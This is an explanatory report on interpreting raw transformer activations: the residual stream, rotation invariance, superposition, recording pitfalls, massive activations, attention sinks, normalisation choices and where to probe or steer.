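# Interpreting unlabelled neural network activations: what a researcher needs to know

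## What are raw activations, and why do they not explain themselves?

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input. They differ from the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, because each new sentence produces new activations. In a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, activations are long vectors containing the information that the model uses to predict the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs, record these vectors and try to work out what they represent, but the recordings come without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about a model's computation but are opaque to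 a human reader "as lists of raw numbers".

### One token's path through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, such as "Barack", the model looks up a vector of fixed length in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector's length, called the model's width, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues.

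The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, and each block computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at one token position after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as

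$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention block moves information between positions through several heads that run in parallel. Each head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, uses those weights to average information from their streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times the width, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to the stream's width. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron.

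After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final stream vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers to see what the layers contribute. Each token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so the model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. After "Barack", it gives "Obama" a high score whatever came before. In a full model, attention heads can add information from the earlier text. If that text is an alphabetical list of first names, the added information can lower the score for "Obama".

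Each layer's attention and MLP blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so after layer 20 the stream is the sum of the original embedding and forty block outputs. A recording of the stream contains only that sum, not the individual outputs. Many components also share the stream. For a 50-layer model, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" counts about 100 neurons before the midpoint for every dimension of the stream, and about 100 after it. The paper predicts that such bottlenecks will be unusually hard to interpret.

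### The shape of a recording

A researcher who saves the residual stream after every layer gets an array, or tensor, with three axes: layer, token position and coordinate. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces, on a text of 1,000 tokens,

$$32 \times 1{,}000 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072{,}000$$

numbers. At two bytes each they fill about 262 megabytes, for a text of a page or two. Saving the MLP neurons as well would add some 524 million more at the usual ratio of four neurons to each stream coordinate. Some newer designs add an axis. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examines models with hyper-connections, which carry several residual streams side by side, and points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

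Anyone who has the text can interpret two of the three axes. Index 7 on the layer axis means the seventh layer, and index 412 on the token axis means the 412th token, which a reader can look up. Nobody assigned index 2,051 on the coordinate axis to a topic or a part of speech, so a reader cannot look up its meaning. Better documentation would not help, because the model would work just as well with entirely different numbers in its residual stream.

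### Why the coordinates carry no assigned meaning

The argument rests on rotation. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that its own transpose undoes: $QQ^\top = I$. Multiplying by $Q$ turns all vectors together and keeps their lengths and the angles between them. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream in this way without changing its output. With stream vectors written as rows, the procedure is as follows:

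1. Multiply the embedding matrix by $Q$, so that each stream vector $x$ starts out as $xQ$.
2. Multiply every matrix through which a block reads the stream by $Q^\top$. Since $xQQ^\top = x$, the block receives exactly what it received before.
3. Multiply every matrix through which a block adds to the stream by $Q$, so that its addition arrives in the rotated coordinates.
4. Multiply the unembedding by $Q^\top$.

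The rotation changes the numbers in the recorded stream but leaves every word score the same. For example, in two dimensions, if the stream is (3, 4) and a neuron's input weights are (1, 0), the neuron's input is 3. A quarter turn changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the weights to (0, 1), and the input is still 3. The stream's first coordinate has changed from 3 to −4 without affecting anything the model does.

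Transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, and this step could break the proof. Root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation divides the vector by its size, which rotation does not change, so the two operations do not interfere. But most models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which does depend on the axes. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating solves this. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too.

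The result also holds in real models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a 200-million-parameter model. This changed its test loss, about 3.02, by far less than retraining the model from a different random start does. There is also evidence that training settles on a different rotation each time. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters each, identical except for their random starting points. A tool fitted to reconstruct one model's activations did worse on another's than guessing the average. After a single rotation, estimated from one batch of activations, the tool worked almost as well as it did on the original model. McCann has not tested models above 10 billion parameters, but on this evidence a researcher can't infer anything about coordinate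 2,051 in one model from a finding about coordinate 2,051 in another, even if the models differ only in their random starting points.

Real streams depart from the theory in that a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer, whereas a stream with arbitrary axes should have spread large values evenly. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, strengthened the case by training similar models with different algorithms. They measured kurtosis, a statistic that equals 3 for a bell curve and rises with extreme values, and got 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain gradient descent. Adam may not be the whole cause, since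 the models in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) still used it but reached much smaller activations through changes of architecture. The same coordinates stand out whatever the input, and Kaul and colleagues infer that they are by-products of training and represent nothing in the text, despite their large values.

All this concerns the residual stream. MLP neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which fixes the axes.

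### Features, concepts and directions

If single coordinates of the stream mean nothing, meaning has to lie in combinations of them. This report uses three terms to discuss these combinations. A concept is something a person can name, such as French text or a false statement. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. A network may also fail to represent a concept that people find obvious. A direction is a unit vector in activation space along which one may read or change a feature's strength.

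Researchers use "feature" in different ways, so a reader has to check the definition in each paper. Barez and colleagues allow concepts that have no natural human description, and they use "feature" only for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects the related behaviour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions of "feature" and did not commit to any. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still list the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's main gaps.

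A stream with two coordinates shows how directions work. Let French text have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and legal language the direction (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to it. A passage that is strongly French (strength 3) and mildly legal (strength 1) gives the activation

$$3 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) + 1 \times (-0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.8,\ 2.6).$$

A researcher who knows the French direction can multiply each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and add the results. This sum, 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.6, recovers exactly 3. The same calculation with the legal direction gives 1. Without the directions, the researcher has only 1.8 and 2.6, neither of which measures anything by itself, and no way to choose among the infinitely many pairs of axes that would fit them.

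The example assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions that add together. This holds for many concepts, but Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong version, in which every concept has a direction, is false for some models.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so any more must overlap. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

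A small example shows why it matters that features are rarely active together. Five features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readout is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every value and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the readout is 0.19 along each of their directions and 0.62 along the direction of feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. The same filtering then leaves only feature 2, so the readout misses both active features and reports an inactive one. Such collisions do little harm if they seldom happen, and wide models have far more room to avoid them because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about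 1/64.

Superposition also makes recorded activations harder to decode. When there are more possible features than coordinates, many different mixtures of features add up to the same activation vector, so even a researcher who knows every feature's direction cannot tell from the vector alone which mixture produced it. To pick one, the researcher has to bring in an assumption from outside the data, usually that only a few features are active at once. Researchers have not settled whether large models rely on superposition. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would predict, but Barez and colleagues caution that this can also happen in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

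### From a bare tensor to a labelled feature

Websites such as Neuronpedia show what a finished interpretation looks like. A page on a direction for French text would name the direction, list the passages on which it was most active, and show which words become more likely when a researcher adds it to the stream. The tensor of 131 million numbers contains none of this. Somebody had to find the direction, run the model over a large body of text, read the top passages, choose a name that fits them, then intervene and watch the output. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into decomposition, description and validation. They also describe the opposite route, starting with a concept and searching the network for whatever corresponds to it. Either way, the label is a conjecture that the data may refute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines features as hypotheses about the variables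 a model uses. An outside auditor who has only the activations, and not the text or the model, cannot even list the passages.

Interpreting activations draws on knowledge of, among other things, the model's architecture and the geometry and statistics of high-dimensional data. A researcher has to know which vector the software saved, whether it was saved before or after normalisation, and whether the model has one residual stream or several. Without knowing the geometry and statistics, a researcher can mistake a few outlier coordinates for a discovery.

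Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that seems to stand for "blue". Evidence for that reading would be that the neuron is strongly active on the word and near zero elsewhere, and that changing its value shifts the model towards or away from blue-related output. Each condition needs its own test, with inputs chosen so that the claim could fail.

The last is the subject matter of the concept itself. A person who cannot tell a legal text from an official letter cannot judge whether a direction tracks legal language or just a formal tone. Sometimes the subject is far from anything the task suggests. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People do such sums by carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood what it was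 doing only in retrospect.

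## What must be checked before the recorded numbers are analysed?

Recording code can save the wrong vector without raising an error. The array has the expected shape and contains plausible numbers, so the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody fails to reproduce a finding. The researcher therefore starts by establishing exactly what the code saved.

### Which vector, from which layer

Every transformer layer contains several vectors of the same width. Including the normalisation step that the earlier layer equations left out, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write a single attention or MLP block as

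$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)),$$

where $H_i$ is the residual stream entering the block and $F_i$ is the block's computation. A researcher could save the stream before the block, the normalised copy that the block reads, the block's output, or the stream after the addition. The normalised copy is easy to mistake for the stream, but it has lost the stream's length, because RMSNorm rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$ for a width of $d$.

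Many researchers load open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which does not name the parts of different models consistently. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) also reports that version 4.54 caused silent bugs in many experiments because Qwen and Llama layers began to return a tensor instead of a tuple containing one. Code that took item 0 of a layer's output to get the whole activation tensor then got only the activations for the first text in the batch. Dumas's library gives layers uniform names and checks at start-up that outputs have the right shapes and that changing an activation changes the output.

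Layer numbering also varies. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues count its attention and MLP blocks separately, which makes 64, and trace its largest activations to block 4. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces them to layer 2, which is layer 1 in code that counts from zero. In Hugging Face's list of hidden states, item 0 is the embedding, so item 9 is the output of the layer numbered 8 in the code. For many models, only the last item has gone through the final normalisation.

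Layer numbers are easy to get wrong. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), which studies how a Llama model's ratings of a story's emotions change from sentence to sentence, gives layer 9 in one appendix for the experiments that alter activations. A plot in the next appendix has layer 9 in its title but layer 8 in its caption, with a note in the caption that the title's indexes are "off by 1". Another plot has layers 8 to 15 in its title and 7 to 14 in its caption. Both ranges contain eight layers, but the main text mentions a span of 7. An error of one layer need not change the conclusions, but anyone who wants to reuse the directions has to work out which layer they came from.

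### Which text the model received

The token axis depends on how the software prepared the text. Tokenisers often tokenise a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it. In Dumas's example, "London" may be a single token after a space but start with the token "Lon" otherwise. Many tokenisers also put a start marker before the text. If a researcher leaves it out, the first word moves into the first position, where models produce abnormal activations.

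Models trained as assistants normally receive input in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The same sentence produces different activations with and without the template, because attention carries information from the markers into later tokens. Bigelow and colleagues recorded activations on the story alone and added a question only when they wanted a rating. A replication that included the question in both the recording and rating runs would record different activations.

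To process texts of different lengths together, software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding is on the right, code that reads the last position of a short text records the activation at a padding token. A researcher can find most of these errors by printing each token beside its position for a few texts from a real batch.

### Numerical precision

Models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 2,048 and 4,096 its values are 16 apart, so it stores 2,622 as 2,624, and adding 0.2 to that value leaves it unchanged. Compressing the weights, as Bigelow and colleagues did by storing them in 4 bits, slightly changes the model and therefore its activations.

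Even with 32-bit numbers, rounding can cause large errors when a calculation subtracts two large, nearly equal values. *JLence*, a public code repository that reproduces an interpretability method on a Mac, estimates the effect of an activation by nudging it up and down and subtracting the results. On Gemma-2-9b, the error was 0.5% with a step of 0.1, 7% with 0.01 and 33% with 0.001. The error grew because smaller steps produced smaller differences, which rounding distorted more.

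### The replay test

One test catches many of these mistakes at once: put the saved activation back, run the remaining layers and see whether the original output returns. If the researcher replays it into the same text, however, the test succeeds even when the code that should overwrite the stream does nothing. A safer version uses two texts:

1. Run text A and save its final word scores and the stream at every token position after the chosen layer.
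2. Run text B, which has the same number of tokens, and overwrite its stream after that layer with the one saved from A.
3. Compare the resulting scores with those of text A.

To check recorded activations by recomputing the model's output scores from them, the researcher needs the activations at every position, because attention in later layers also uses the earlier tokens. The check is simplest after the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. *JLence* ran this check on four Qwen and Gemma models and reproduced their scores with a maximum difference of 0.0. That required copying every detail of the readout, including a Gemma-2 function that keeps scores between −30 and 30.

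Two runs of the same text may not give exactly the same numbers, because the order in which a processor adds numbers can depend on what else is in the batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of DeepSeek's open models, describes routines that give bit-for-bit identical results whatever the batch. Without such routines, a researcher can run one text in two different batches and use the difference between the results as the tolerance.

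The test still passes even if the researcher used the wrong chat template throughout, or saved the right tensor but later looked up the wrong token in it.

Newer architectures need more than one saved vector per token. DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream from $d$ numbers to $n \times d$, and each block updates it by

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell).$$

The block reads only the mixture $A_\ell X_\ell$. Saving only this mixture fails the replay test, even though it has the usual $d$ entries, because the next state also depends on the rest of $X_\ell$. The four-stream model in *Ablate and Rescue* has a width of 1,280, so its complete state has 5,120 numbers per token. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, the token's identity determines which of several alternative MLPs, called experts, process it. Replaying text A's stream into text B in those layers would therefore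 use the wrong experts. The researcher can replay it into text A instead, after confirming that overwriting the stream with zeros changes the output.

Attention residuals, a design from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot, replace the running sum. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each block's input is a weighted average of earlier outputs, with weights that the model computes for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a version that uses fewer resources by grouping the outputs of four transformer layers into one sum. To restart such a model partway through, a researcher must save all the completed sums and the unfinished one. Widely available models already use attention residuals. One is Kimi K3, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* dates the release of its weights to 27 July 2026.

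### A few enormous values

Even in a recording that passes every test, a few very large numbers can outweigh all the others and make the analysis misleading. Sun, Chen and colleagues found a value of 2,622 in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B had at most four massive activations among some 40,000 numbers, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, massive activations also occurred at words such as "and" and "of". Massive activations differ from outlier coordinates, which are large across many tokens, and the two did not overlap in the two LLaMA2 models checked.

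If one entry of a 4,096-number vector is 2,622 and the rest are about 0.2, that entry accounts for more than 99.99% of the squared length. If one token in a thousand is like this, such as the first token of each text, that single coordinate contributes about 98% of the dataset's variance. A principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, would return that coordinate first, and it would show only where each text begins.

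The model nevertheless depends on these values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual values instead left it at 69%, so they act as constants that contain almost no information about the particular text. A researcher can therefore leave the affected tokens out of a statistical analysis, but needs to keep the values in any activations that go back into the model.

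Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how the values arise. In one or two early blocks, usually MLPs, the output at an affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$F_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a direction shared by the affected coordinates and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output. Late blocks then add opposite values and cancel the excess. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds an abrupt start in one layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to one coordinate of the MLP's input, whose position is fixed in each model.

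The first token reliably triggers massive activations because it can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way whatever follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and over 98% produced massive activations. The activation vectors of these tokens then point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first tokens of a poem and a contract would therefore look nearly identical in the middle layers.

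### Attention sinks, and what newer designs changed

In standard attention, the weights a head gives to the available tokens must sum to 1, even when no token is useful. Much of the weight then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Someone who treats attention weights as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that this token, the start marker, is the most important part of the text.

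Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7% of attention on average, and 83% in one layer. They then trained a version with a gate, which multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. The gate lets a head contribute almost nothing without sending its attention to a sink. The first token's share fell to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Placing the gate earlier, on the values that attention averages, reduced the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token.

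Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated the two effects further by training 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one respect at a time. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The sink ratio is roughly the share of attention heads that concentrate on the first token.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
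| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 202 | 4.5% |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

A researcher should measure both sinks and the largest activation, because the model in the last row has fewer sinks than the standard model but its largest activation is ten times as large.

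The benefit of gating also varies between experiments. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that it reduced both effects in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) did not reproduce the published effect in models of about one million parameters, which are too small to settle what happens in large ones. They also note that nobody has published these measurements for Kimi K3, which has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69. DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so a head's weights can sum to almost zero. A check that attention weights sum to 1, such as the one in Dumas's library, would reject a correct recording from this model.

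### Vectors that grow with depth

The residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer because each block adds to it. If 64 blocks each added a vector of length 1, the stream would have length 64 if all the vectors pointed the same way, but only 8 if they were all at right angles to each other. Rizwan and colleagues note that as the stream grows, each layer's share of it shrinks.

Raw distances and strengths are hard to compare across layers when the length of the residual stream vector differs between them. Adding a direction with strength 5 changes a vector of length 10 considerably but changes one of length 100 very little. Similarly, if a feature's readout and the length of the whole vector both double between two layers, the feature may not have become more prominent. Reporting strengths as a fraction of the typical vector length at that layer avoids this problem, provided that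 massive activations do not determine the typical length.

Attention residuals weaken the trend. Their weights are positive and sum to 1, so the mixture that a block reads cannot be longer than the longest vector in it. *Attention Residuals* (Chen et al., 2026) reports more uniform output sizes across depth in a 48-billion-parameter model.

### The shared mean, and three ways to correct the data

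Activations are often anisotropic, meaning they cluster around some directions instead of spreading evenly. One cause is a large mean shared by all the vectors. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the shared offset (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0, so the high similarity came entirely from the offset.

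Centring means subtracting the mean, so the result depends on which examples are averaged. The mean of just these two vectors is (10, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it gives (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1, so two unrelated vectors look like opposites. Using a mean from many varied texts avoids this. Centring also removes whatever all the examples have in common. If every text is French, it removes most of the evidence for a French direction.

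There are two common ways to scale activations. The first divides each vector by its length, which makes layers easier to compare but discards how strongly features are active. If nothing else is active, a feature at 3 becomes indistinguishable from the same feature at 1. This method also shrinks every other entry at a token with a massive activation. In the earlier example, RMSNorm turns the entry of 2,622 into about 64 and the others into about 0.005, whereas entries at an ordinary token average about 1 in size. The second method divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the dataset. This stops a few coordinates from dominating, but it magnifies coordinates that contain little except noise. It also depends on the stream's arbitrary axes, so a rotation can alter the result even when it has no effect on the model's output.

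Whitening goes further and removes correlations between coordinates as well. If $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, the whitened activation is

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

Every direction in $z$ has variance 1, so whitening removes differences in variance even where they reflected how much the model used each direction. A rounding error of 0.1 in a direction whose standard deviation was 0.1 becomes as large as a real difference of 10 in a direction whose standard deviation was 10. Whitening 4,096 coordinates also takes at least 4,097 activation vectors, because with fewer than that some directions have no measured variance and the formula divides by zero. A stable estimate takes many more vectors.

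A researcher must convert a direction found in the whitened activations $z$ before using it on the model. If $w$ reads a feature from $z$, then $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$ reads the same feature from the original activations. To shift $z$ by $v$, the researcher must add $\Sigma^{1/2}v$ to the original activations. Adding the reading direction $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$ instead would move them mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary.

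## Which layers and tokens should be studied?

A 32-layer model that processes 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 residual stream vectors, but most analyses use only one per text. A researcher who picks the wrong one can conclude that the model does not represent a concept, even though the concept is easy to find a few layers or tokens away.

### What changes with depth

Researchers commonly divide a language model's layers into three stages. Early layers represent the word itself, its position and its grammar, middle layers combine words into meanings, and late layers prepare the next word. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses this account to explain where it found a direction for correct answers. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best layer for reading that direction lay at 56% to 70% of the depth. This result is weaker support for the account than it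 seems, because the search started at a nominal 60% of the depth and could not have found an earlier peak.

The claim about early layers rests largely on older studies of BERT (2018) and similar models, which process a whole text at once, and it may not apply to models that process text from left to right. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) tracked the main directions of variation from layer to layer in 31 models. The path of these directions bent most sharply at 56% of the depth in BERT-like models and at 78% in ordinary language models.

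Lenses, which convert an intermediate activation into a list of candidate next words, give more direct evidence about the late stage. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer's activation. A tuned lens first passes the activation through a linear map, which researchers train separately for each layer so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions.

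*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied tuned lenses to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top candidates at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of those early candidates changed by the last layer. The common tokens might come from the lens instead of the model, since a lens trained to match the final predictions does best by proposing common tokens when an activation gives it little information. Gupta and colleagues checked the lens for this and also ran an experiment that does not need a lens.

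That experiment used activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input. The researchers saved the activation at the answer position while Pythia-6.9B was classifying the sentiment of a text, then inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D after a swap in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in a later layer, where the activation already determined which kind of answer the model would give. The tuned lens showed the change at about the same layers.

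The number of layers needed to predict a word also depends on the word. Function words and punctuation reached the top of the candidate list in earlier layers than nouns and verbs, and in a three-token answer such as "New York City" the first token needed more layers than the other two. A layer sweep over mixed tokens averages out these differences.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and examined which directions each lens corrected most. These directions changed quickly over the first 20% of layers, slowly over the next 59%, and quickly again over the last 21%. The eventual next word was the leading candidate at 20% of positions at the start and at 35% by the end of the first stage. The logit lens detected almost none of this before the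 last stage, so anyone relying on it alone would conclude that prediction starts much later than it does.

Deeper models mostly had a longer middle stage, while the first and last stages kept roughly the same number of layers. Percentage depth is therefore a poor guide to which stage a layer belongs to near either end of the model. If the last stage takes six layers, it occupies 21% of a 28-layer model but 9% of a 64-layer one, so it is safer to locate that stage by counting back from the output.

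*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar late change in Gemma-3-4B. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The number of directions related to the upcoming noun rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24.

### Intermediate layers against the final one

Many applications use a model's final layer to represent a text. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made a single vector for each text from each layer of several models, and compared the layers on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The result held for Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

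Their explanation is that the final layer specialises in the training task, whereas middle layers keep the content of a text and drop some of its detail. To measure this they used an entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variation that lies along the $i$-th main direction, then

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy $S$ is 0 when all the variation lies along one direction and 0.69 when two directions share it equally. In left-to-right models, $S$ fell sharply in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as compression. Massive activations would also lower $S$, so a researcher would have to exclude the affected tokens before treating low entropy as a sign of abstraction.

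The comparison also slightly favours intermediate layers because it compares the best of many layers with a single final one, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. This bias might fully explain a gain of 2%, but not one of 16%.

Other work also suggests studying the middle layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study of multilingual models in which activations for different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the model, then less alike. The Jacobian lens, explained in a later section, also identifies a band of middle layers.

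"The middle" is too vague a guide for choosing a layer, because the best layer can differ between models. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, gave two models the same emotion-classification task and measured how well a classifier could use their activations to distinguish pairs of emotions. The best layer was 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (48% of the depth) and 27 of 32 in Mistral-7B (84%). In Gemma, however, average accuracy was above 90% at every layer and varied little, so the best layer had only a small advantage over the others.

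### The best layer for reading and the best for steering

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. Several studies from 2026 found that the layer where a probe is most accurate can be far from the layer where steering works best, though researchers often use the probe's best layer for both.

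In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They evaluated probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For steering, they chose the block of five neighbouring layers with the largest effect.

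| Behaviour | Best layer for reading | AUROC there | Best block for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

They suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. The deception result is weak evidence for this, because AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so a researcher who used layer 20 would have lost almost nothing. For the other two behaviours, the best layer for reading came nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block. The steering score measured how far steering moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. In most tests on new kinds of data, steering hardly changed what the model itself wrote, so the best blocks for changing its behaviour might be different.

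In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in three omni-modal models, which take text, sound and images. They trained probes at each layer. They then added an emotion direction at one layer at a time, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in the generated text. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

| Model | Best depth for reading | Best depth for steering | Correlation between the two curves |
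|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Across the three models, the best reading depth ranged from 0.29 to 1.00, while the best steering depth ranged only from 0.48 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should steer any such model at its middle-to-late layers. Three models are little evidence for a general rule, and the third, MiniCPM, supports it poorly. When they steered MiniCPM towards joy at four layers together, the effect was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval that included zero, so its best steering layer may be due to noise.

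Their headline figure is that steering Qwen in four middle-to-late layers was 26 times as effective as steering at its single best reading layer. Between single layers, the ratio was only about seven (an effect of 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.02 at layer 27), and both confidence intervals included zero. A larger sweep did confirm that steering had almost no effect in the last few layers.

The probing and steering curves are also more alike than their peaks suggest. Qwen's probe had reached 95% of its maximum accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering, and gained little over the remaining seven layers. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to count the curves as separate if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion. A probe can therefore rule out layers where a concept is hard to read, even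 if the layer where it is most accurate is a bad place to steer.

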